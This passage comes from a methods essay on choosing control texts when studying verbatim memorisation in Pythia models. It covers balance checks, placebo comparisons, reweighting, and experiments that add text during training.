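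The 900 pairs are also a maximum, because reaching that number means using all 50 unmemorised licences as controls, however poorly their formatting fits, and a caliper would probably reject some of them. Licences fall from 15% of the memorised set to less than 6% of the matched set, and the results apply only to the sequences that have a match.

The prose cell has over 400 candidates for every memorised sequence, but using more of them would add little precision. In Rosenbaum and Rubin's calculation for the barbiturate study, a second control for each child would have reduced the standard error by about 13%, and using all 7,027 controls would have reduced it by 28%. Each additional neighbour is also a slightly worse match.

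Reusing the 50 licences would produce 1,000 pairs but no new evidence about unmemorised licences. *Assessing Balance*, a guide to the widely used matching program MatchIt, gives an example in which 185 treated people share 82 controls. Some controls are used many times, so the 82 carry only as much information as about 46 controls used equally.

### Standardised mean differences

The usual measure of balance is the standardised mean difference (SMD), calculated for each feature:

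SMD = (mean of memorised sequences − mean of controls) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation comes from the full memorised set and stays the same before and after matching, so that a change in the spread is not mistaken for a change in the difference.

Suppose memorised code averages 6.0 line breaks, with a standard deviation of 3.0, and code in the pool averages 4.5. The SMD is 0.50. If the matched controls average 5.8, it falls to 0.07.

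MatchIt recommends an absolute SMD below 0.1 for every variable, and below 0.05 for those likely to affect the outcome most. Stuart allows up to 0.25 in studies that also use regression to adjust for the remaining differences, and adds that the ratio of the two groups' variances should be between 0.5 and 2. The stricter limits are more suitable here because formatting can strongly affect a model's activity.

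Matched groups can have similar averages and still differ in important ways. In MatchIt's example data on workers' earnings, the matched groups had similar average earnings in 1974, with an SMD of −0.05. But 71% of the treated group had earned nothing that year, compared with 49% of the controls, an SMD of 0.48. The same problem could easily arise with digits, since many sequences have none and a few consist mostly of numbers. Researchers should therefore check the share of sequences with no digits as well as the average.

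Researchers should also calculate the standardised mean differences within each document type. If memorised code has more line breaks than its controls and memorised lists have fewer, the overall difference could be zero.

A non-significant p-value does not show good balance. Stuart describes an example in which randomly discarding controls appeared to improve balance only because the smaller sample gave the test less power.

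Passing these checks doesn't guarantee an unbiased result either. In simulations in *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026), matching brought the average absolute SMD below 0.035 for all five variables, but the confidence intervals still contained the true effect less often than they should have. The paper attributes this to analysing inexact matches as though treatment had been random.

### A surface-only classifier

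An SMD measures the difference in a single feature, or in a combination of features that the researcher chose to test. A surface-only classifier can also detect combinations that nobody anticipated, such as memorised code that has few line breaks only when it also has many digits.

Researchers train a classifier on some of the pairs to distinguish memorised sequences from controls, using only subset, document type and formatting. They then test it on pairs left out of training. If matching has worked, the classifier can't use these features to tell which sequence is memorised, and its accuracy should be close to 50%.

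In the example, a classifier that labels everything except prose as memorised would correctly classify 90% of the memorised sequences and 88% of the random controls, a balanced accuracy of 89%. On the 900 matched pairs, the same rule scores exactly 50%, because both groups contain the same number of prose sequences. A trained classifier could still find differences in formatting within each type.

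A reasonable pass mark is an average of 55% across several splits, with every pair used once as test data. With 1,800 test sequences, the standard error is about 1.2 percentage points. Testing only a fifth of the pairs would raise it to 2.6 points, which is too large to reliably tell 50% from 55%.

A poor classifier would pass matched and unmatched controls alike, so it should first be tested on separating the memorised set from random controls, where it should score at least 89% in this example. Controls also fail the check if the classifier scores well below 50%, because reversing its labels would then separate the two sets. With very few sequences, scores can fall far from 50% in either direction by chance. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* found in a simulation that an uninformative probe, scored in whichever direction was better, averaged 66% with seven held-out sequences and 57% with 30.

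This check is related to the propensity score. In a perfectly matched set, every sequence would have a propensity score of one half, and no classifier could do better than chance. MatchIt warns against relying on balance in the score used for matching, because matching tends to balance that score even when individual variables still differ. The check therefore needs a new classifier, trained on the matched pairs. MatchIt also lists established statistics that compare whole distributions at once, such as the energy distance, which could provide a second check.

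If the check fails, the features the classifier relies on most are the ones to add to the matching distance. If it passes, the classifier's score is still the right baseline for a probe. A probe that reaches 58% improves very little on a surface-only classifier that reaches 54%.

### A placebo comparison

The next check applies the study's entire method to two groups of sequences that the model has not memorised. One has the same domain mix as the memorised sequences, and the other is a random sample of the pool. Any difference between them must come from something other than memorisation, so it shows how large an effect domain alone can produce.

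The 900 matched controls can serve as the first group. If M is the average activity for the matched memorised sequences, C the average for their controls and R the average for the random sample, then

M − R = (M − C) + (C − R).

The left side, M − R, is the result of an unmatched study. The placebo difference, C − R, is the part of that result due to composition, and M − C is the part that remains after matching.

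Suppose a component's average activity on unmemorised text is 2.0 for code and 0.5 for everything else. Two thirds of the matched controls are code, so C is 1.50. A tenth of the random sample is code, so R is 0.65. If M is 1.60, an unmatched comparison would give a difference of 0.95 (M − R). The placebo difference (C − R) is 0.85, so domain accounts for 89% of the unmatched difference. The matched difference (M − C) is 0.10.

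Studies of where a model stores text should repeat the comparison at every layer. If the placebo difference peaks at the same layer as the unmatched result, the peak's location is not evidence about memorisation.

Comparing two sets of matched controls tests the matching, because the difference between them should be close to zero. The pool has enough code, lists and prose to provide a second set from the next-nearest neighbours. Stuart describes comparisons between control groups as an established way to test whether a study has overlooked an important difference. C − R has no such target value, because a large value only confirms that random controls would have been misleading.

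*Probe-Geometry Alignment* made this kind of comparison with its hand-written controls. The memorised MIT licence begins "Permission is hereby granted", and one control begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions". A probe trained to separate these controls from a second set of paraphrases reached about 70% accuracy in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 80% in Mistral-7B, although the models had memorised neither set. The paper subtracts this accuracy from its main result. The subtraction may be too small, because both sets of controls are odd legal English, unlike the real licence.

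The same paper tested an untrained copy of Pythia 70M, which cannot have memorised anything. The gap between the main result and the placebo still averaged 0.19 across layers, against 0.32 in the trained model, so more than half of the average gap could arise without memorisation. The untrained model's gap was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last, while the trained model's peaked at 0.64 in the fourth of its six layers. This makes the result for the deeper layers more convincing. Even there, the gap could reflect style or document type, which only a trained model could have learned to represent.

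A placebo test would also help interpret *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), which tests a gate intended to interrupt word-for-word reproduction. For Pythia 2.8B, the paper compares how often the gate activates on 480 memorised sequences and on 1,174 random Pile sequences without a long verbatim run. A gate that responded to code rather than memorisation would also activate more often on the memorised sequences. Running the gate on unmemorised code, licences and lists would show how much of its selectivity comes from domain.

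### Transfer from code to prose

A probe may pass these checks because it detects memorisation, or because it detects a difference between memorised code and its controls that the features do not measure. To investigate this, researchers can train the probe on the 600 code pairs and test it on the 100 prose pairs. A difference specific to code, such as the age of the software, should not help the probe with prose.

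The share of prose pairs in which the probe gives the memorised sequence the higher value is a fairer measure than accuracy at a fixed cut-off. Prose may produce lower values than code throughout, and a probe with a fixed cut-off would then label all the prose as unmemorised and score 50%, even if it ranked every pair correctly. Chance on the pairwise measure is 50%, and with 100 pairs a score above about 60% would be good evidence of transfer.

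If a probe trained on code also works on prose, that would suggest it has found something common to memorised code and memorised prose. This could still be a surface difference from the controls, such as more internal repetition, so the surface-only classifier should be tested the same way. If that classifier also transfers from code to prose, the probe's success is much weaker evidence that it has found anything beyond surface features.

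Failure on prose is harder to interpret. The probe may have learned a surface feature of code, but Pythia may also process memorised code and prose differently. Chen and colleagues found that, in the 12B model, the attention heads that matter for memorised text overlap between subsets only slightly more than chance would predict. A probe that works on well-matched code pairs but not on prose may therefore have found a real effect that is limited to code.

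*Probe-Geometry Alignment* reports a small example of successful transfer to code. Its GPT-2 Medium experiment used seven memorised texts, including four licences and one code snippet. When the researchers held out the snippet, the probe trained on no code but still classified the snippet and its control correctly every time. This is encouraging, but the result rests on one snippet tested with 24 different introductions.

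The researchers also tested the probe on unmemorised text. At the layer where it worked best, it labelled only 14.9% of 19 ordinary legal passages as memorised. A probe on the input embeddings, which reflect little beyond the tokens themselves, labelled 93.9% of them that way, so the deeper probe was evidently not just detecting legal language. But it also labelled the unmemorised code as memorised. The researchers attribute this to the model assigning several of those snippets a high enough probability to pass their screen for memorised text. A probe that responded to predictable code would make the same error, and a screen based on probability cannot distinguish the two explanations. Testing whether the model reproduces each snippet exactly would help distinguish them.

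## When is matching the wrong remedy, and what can replace it?

Matching fails when a text has no true controls, and it misleads when researchers match on the properties through which memorisation comes about. For example, Pythia may reproduce nearly every copy of a famous licence, which leaves no unmemorised version for comparison. Researchers can instead leave code out of the study, analyse each domain separately or reweight the controls. They can also continue a model's training with and without a chosen text, then compare the two models on that text.

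### Texts that have no controls

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so two identical 64-token sequences get the same result on the 32-token test, apart from rounding differences between machines. A memorised passage therefore can't have an exact copy among the controls for the same model. This matters little for most code, because the Pile contains many similar functions that the model does not reproduce.

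A famous licence may have no suitable control. If the model reproduces every paragraph, wherever the window starts, the only remaining candidates are altered copies and obscure licences. The matching procedure rejects altered copies because the model has stored nearly all of their wording. An obscure licence is the same type of document, but it may appear three times in the corpus while the famous one appears thousands of times. Comparing the two would then mix the effects of memorisation and repetition.

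Statisticians call the missing condition common support, or overlap. For every domain d that contains memorised sequences, it requires

P(memorised | d) < 1,

so that some sequences in the domain can serve as controls. A larger pool helps when controls are rare, but it can't help when there are none.

A study can drop the sequences that have no match, but its result then describes a different set of texts. Suppose that in the invented set of 1,000 memorised sequences, 150 of which are licences, memorisation raises a component's activity by 0.9 on licences and by 0.1 on everything else. The average effect is 0.22. A study that finds controls for only 50 of the licences will report 0.14, and one that finds none will report 0.10. Each figure is correct for the sequences it covers, but presenting 0.10 as the effect for everything Pythia has memorised would be a mistake.

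A study in this position can report a range. If the effect on licences could be anywhere from 0 to 1, the average for all 1,000 sequences lies between 0.085 and 0.235. The study should also state which document types it lost and how many sequences each contained.

### Over-matching

Over-matching means making the controls so similar to the memorised sequences that part of the effect disappears. The main danger is matching on predictability. Suppose a licence had a loss of 2.0 per token before the model trained on it and 0.05 afterwards. An unmemorised text with a loss of 0.05 is not a useful control for the licence, because it is probably either one that the model can mostly work out, such as a numbered list with a single gap, or one that it has almost memorised.

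Researchers can avoid this by measuring predictability before the model sees the text. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, first trained a model on web pages alone and used it to score excerpts from Project Gutenberg books. They removed excerpts that this model already knew and divided the rest into 12 groups with similar perplexities. They then trained new models that saw the excerpts between 1 and 128 times, depending on the group. Initial predictability could not easily explain differences in recall between the groups.

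It is much harder to find a model that wasn't trained on the texts Pythia memorised. An early checkpoint can stand in for one if the text is a rare passage, but not if it is a common licence. If a licence has 10,000 copies spread evenly over Pythia's 143,000 training steps, the model has already trained on about 70 of them by step 1,000. A different model was probably trained on the licence too.

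Matching on predictability before training makes sense for a study of what happens inside the model when it recites a passage, because predictable text may produce different activity whether or not the model has memorised it. Matching is the wrong remedy when the question is why Pythia memorises code more often than prose, because it can remove the difference that needs explaining. In an invented corpus, the model memorises 3% of code and 0.5% of prose overall, but 1.2% and 0.8% among equally predictable sequences. Code is therefore six times as likely to be memorised before matching and 1.5 times as likely after it. Reporting both ratios would show that predictability accounts for much of the difference, which a reader couldn't learn from the matched ratio alone.

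Likewise, controls matched on duplicate count help separate memorisation from repetition, but they cannot show how much repetition contributes to memorisation.

### Is domain a confound or part of the phenomenon?

Domain is a confound in a study of where a model stores text, because responding to all code is not evidence that a component stores the text.

Other studies have good reason to treat domain as part of the phenomenon. Pythia memorises code and boilerplate partly because they are repetitive and regular, and a set balanced between code and prose would misrepresent what the model reproduces. Prashanth and colleagues point out that the relevant text depends on the purpose of the study. They suggest that copyright research may need to focus on highly duplicated passages, privacy research on rare ones, and generalisation research on templates. None of these aims requires removing the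 natural differences between domains.

A model may also use its ordinary knowledge of code to recite code. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by replacing parts of a Pythia model's internal activity on a prompt with its activity on an unrelated text. Some of the memorised tokens that followed did not change, and these often depended instead on nearby syntax, such as a closing bracket that depended on the opening one.

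Matching controls by domain is the wrong remedy when a researcher wants to list every component that recitation requires. Reciting a function may require an attention head that matches brackets, but comparing memorised code with other code would cancel that head's contribution, because the model uses it for both. This cancellation is useful when the aim is to find components specific to memorised text. Most studies that claim to locate memorisation have that aim, so they should treat domain as a confound.

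### Leaving code out

Removing code from both groups is the alternative that takes the least work, and Eichin and colleagues did this in their study of Pythia. The estimated effect of memorisation then applies only to the text that passes the filter, which is natural language, a minority of what Pythia memorises.

Filtering suits questions about natural language. Eichin and colleagues, for example, compared when sequences were memorised with the model's progress on BLiMP, a test of English grammar. That comparison would make little sense for C header files. The model's score first plateaued at about step 10,000, by which time much of the memorisation had already happened. After filtering, the researchers still need to match controls to the remaining sequences.

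### Analysing each domain separately

Researchers can keep the code and compare memorised code with other code, and memorised prose with other prose. This gives a separate estimate for each domain and shows whether the estimates differ.

To test which features of a text go with memorisation, Prashanth and colleagues ran dependency tests on all their sequences, then on code and natural language separately. Unlike logistic regression weights, these tests do not assume that memorisation rises or falls in a straight line with each feature. They also avoid the problem that the regressions can give a large weight to a feature that hardly varies.

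The separate tests matter because a relationship can reverse when researchers combine two domains, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The invented figures below show how many sequences a model memorises.

| | With a rare token | Without a rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 200 of 8,000 (2.5%) | 80 of 2,000 (4.0%) |
| Prose | 6 of 2,000 (0.3%) | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) |
| Both together | 206 of 10,000 (2.1%) | 120 of 10,000 (1.2%) |

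Rare tokens are associated with less memorisation when code and prose are considered separately, but with more when they are combined, because code contains more rare tokens than prose and the model memorises more of it.

Prashanth and colleagues present their results as charts and discuss them mainly by memorisation category, but give no numerical estimate of how far code and prose differ. The tests also concern the text, not the model's layers or attention heads, though the same division would work for studies of the model's internals.

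Estimating the effect separately for each document type makes each estimate less precise. With 600 pairs of code and 100 of prose, the confidence interval for prose would be about 2.4 times as wide as the one for code if both varied equally. An effect of the same size in both could then be significant in code but not in prose, so researchers need to test the difference between the two estimates. Making many comparisons also produces many chance findings. With ten document types and 36 layers, there are 360 comparisons, and about 18 would be significant at the usual 5% threshold even if there were no real effects.

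### Reweighting the controls

Reweighting keeps every control but gives more weight to the kinds that are common in the memorised set. The weight for a control in domain d is

w(d) = pM(d) / pC(d),

where pM(d) and pC(d) are again the domain's shares of the memorised set and of the controls. The weighted average of the controls then has the same mix of domains as the memorised set. Subtracting it from the memorised average gives the within-domain part of the difference, which is also what matching on domain estimates.

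The table applies the formula to the invented pool of 50,000 controls.

| Document type | Share of memorised set | Share of controls | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| Licences | 15% | 0.1% | 150 |
| Lists | 15% | 2% | 7.5 |
| Prose | 10% | 87.9% | 0.11 |

Each licence counts as much as about 1,300 prose sequences. To see how much information remains, researchers can calculate the effective sample size:

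(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

with both sums over all controls. For the 50,000 controls, it is about 1,840. That is still plenty, but most studies record a model's activity on far fewer sequences.

In a random sample of 1,000 controls, we would expect only one licence. It would carry 15% of the total weight, and the effective sample size would be about 37. If the component's activity on that licence were 10 instead of 2, the weighted average would rise by 1.2, more than most of the differences in the earlier examples. There is also a 37% chance that the sample would contain no licence, and reweighting could not correct for this lack of common support because the weight would require dividing by zero.

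Researchers can cap the weights to make the result more stable, but some of the original imbalance would return. With a cap of 20, licences would make up only 2% of the weighted controls in the full pool, instead of 15%.

To include formatting as well, researchers can use the propensity score e and give each control a weight of e / (1 − e). These weights are also unstable when e is close to 1. A score of 0.990 gives a weight of 99 and a score of 0.995 gives 199, but few models can estimate the score precisely enough to distinguish the two. Reweighting works best when every domain has many controls. Matching is easier to check, because a researcher can read both members of a pair.

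### Adding text to the training data

The methods above all compare different texts. Huang and colleagues instead compared two models on the same text, using the following procedure.

1. Start from a Pythia checkpoint.
2. Continue training on the original data to produce a control model.
3. Repeat this from the same checkpoint, but replace some of the training sequences with a new text at regular intervals. This produces a treatment model.
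4. Test both models on the new text.

The two models differ only in whether they trained on the added text. The text's subset, document type and formatting are the same for both models, so researchers do not need to find an unmemorised sequence that resembles it.

The team collected 100 passages, each 256 tokens long, that were published after the Pile was assembled. They came from Wikipedia, BBC News, scientific papers, quotations from novels, and code in three recent programming languages (Mojo, Gleam and Carbon). No passage shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. The team also shuffled the tokens in each passage, which kept its vocabulary but left almost no structure to predict.

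They measured the longest stretch of a passage that a model could reproduce when prompted with 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens taken from throughout the passage. In one experiment, they added a passage once, at step 80,000 of Pythia's training. The 6.9B model's best result came 25 to 100 steps later. With batches of 128 sequences, it reproduced 12 ± 3.7 tokens of the original passages. Models reproduced 5 ± 1 tokens of shuffled passages, regardless of model or batch size.

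Both figures are well below 32 tokens, and ordinary Pythia training used batches of 1,024, so each sequence had less influence. Huang and colleagues conclude that models smaller than 6.9B are extremely unlikely to memorise an arbitrary passage after seeing it once. The gap between 12 and 5 tokens may partly reflect guessing, because taking the best match from hundreds of prompts favours lucky guesses, which are more likely with ordinary text.

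In a longer experiment, the 160M model was trained on each passage 40 times and the 2.8B model 20 times. Models started from later checkpoints memorised longer stretches. The models generally memorised more of the original passages than of the shuffled ones, except when the 2.8B model started from step 10,000. The gap narrowed when the passages appeared more often. Since the original and shuffled passages had the same tokens and the same number of repetitions, the result suggests that structure helps a model memorise. Structure is therefore one property that controls should not match in a study of why memorisation happens.

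However, random text may be a poor guide to ordinary memorisation. *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which also uses strings of random tokens, cautions that they may be less representative of what language models memorise than repeated natural text.

### Looking inside the two models

Huang and colleagues also used the pair of 160M models to look for where the memorised text was stored. They copied internal activity from the treatment model into the control model, which had never seen the passage, and checked whether the control model produced the next memorised token. For each layer, they then asked how much of this effect remained when the control model used its own parameters for the final calculation in that layer. The measure for an MLP layer is

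R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none).

Here p_out is the success rate after copying the layer's output, p_in is the rate after copying only its input, and p_none is the rate after copying neither. If the three rates were 40%, 28% and 10%, R would be 18/30, or 60%. A high R means that the control model's own layer can produce most of the improvement from the copied input alone, so the layer probably stores little about the passage.

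R was above 50% in most layers but fell to about 30% in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4 (the model has 12 layers, numbered from zero). The researchers infer that these layers probably hold memorised information, which supports the earlier findings about lower layers. The difference between code and prose cannot explain the drop, because both models processed the same text.

Copying activity from one layer could produce one or two memorised tokens but almost never four, so no single layer held a whole passage. The team excluded about a quarter of the memorised tokens because the control model could already predict them. That was sensible for locating new information, but it means the results do not cover everything the model does when it reproduces a passage.

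### What continued training cannot show

The experiments differed from Pythia's original training in several ways.

| | Repeated-exposure experiments | Original Pythia training |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence length | 256 tokens | About 2,048 tokens |
| Sequences per batch | 128 (160M), 40 (2.8B) | 1,024 |
| Learning rate | Constant | Changed during training |
| Added or duplicated text | New, with exact copies | Often many exact copies and variants |
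| Timing of copies | Within about 2,000 original steps' worth of sequences | Potentially throughout 143,000 steps |

Several of these differences make memorisation easier. A passage that appears once every 50,000 sequences recurs every 12.8 million tokens in the experiment, but about every 102 million in the original training. The researchers also tested the models soon after the last copy, before much further training could weaken the memorisation.

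Whether a model memorises a passage can depend on when the passage appears in training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and added texts at different stages. The final 1B model did not memorise texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. When the texts appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than one trained on them throughout. Short continued training is closer to adding texts in the last quarter, so it probably overstates how much of a passage would remain memorised after a full training run.

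It also misses how memorisation develops early on. In the 1B model, Eichin and colleagues found that more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences were already correct by step 10,000. Huang and colleagues started some runs from steps 1,000 and 10,000, but trained them on data from after step 80,000, with the learning rate from that point.

Another limitation is that researchers chose the added texts and how often to repeat them, so the experiment can show what exposure does but not why people copied the texts that Pythia memorised from its original training data. It also cannot show where Pythia stores the Apache licence, which the starting checkpoint has probably already memorised. Researchers could get closer to that case by writing 50 fictional licence headers and adding 25 to one model's training data and the other 25 to another's. Each header would then be memorised by one model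 and new to the other.

*Hubble* is more realistic for studying full training. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times, which separates the effect of repetition from the effect of simple wording. Their inserted texts include book passages, biographies, conversations and test questions, but no collection of program code or licences. The approach also takes much more computation, because it requires training whole models. By comparison, continuing to train Pythia 2.8B on a million short sequences took Huang and colleagues about 16 hours on one GPU, and the 160M model took about three.

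Comparing checkpoints from before and after the model trained on a sequence also holds the sequence's domain fixed. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, refine this comparison by subtracting the change on text the model never trained on, but their estimates apply to whole batches, not single sequences. The simpler comparison can still expose a false case of memorisation. Stanford AI Lab describes a list of liver enzymes that occurs once in the Pile and that Pythia 6.9B reproduces exactly. An earlier checkpoint could already reproduce the list before training on it.

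### Which design suits which question?

| Research question | Suitable design |
|---|---|
| What does Pythia reproduce? | The full memorised set, without matching |
| Why does it memorise more code than prose? | Comparison between domains, with and without matching on predictability and duplicate count |
| Which components respond specifically to memorised text? | Matched pairs, or reweighting if every domain has many controls |
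| Do code and prose rely on the same components? | Separate analysis by domain, with a direct test of the difference |
| How does a model memorise natural language? | Code filtered out, with the remaining text matched |
| What does repeated exposure change inside a model? | Text added during continued training |
| How long does a model remember a text? | Text added at random during full training |
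| Where does a model store a licence that it always reproduces? | Fictional licences added to training, since the real one has no controls |
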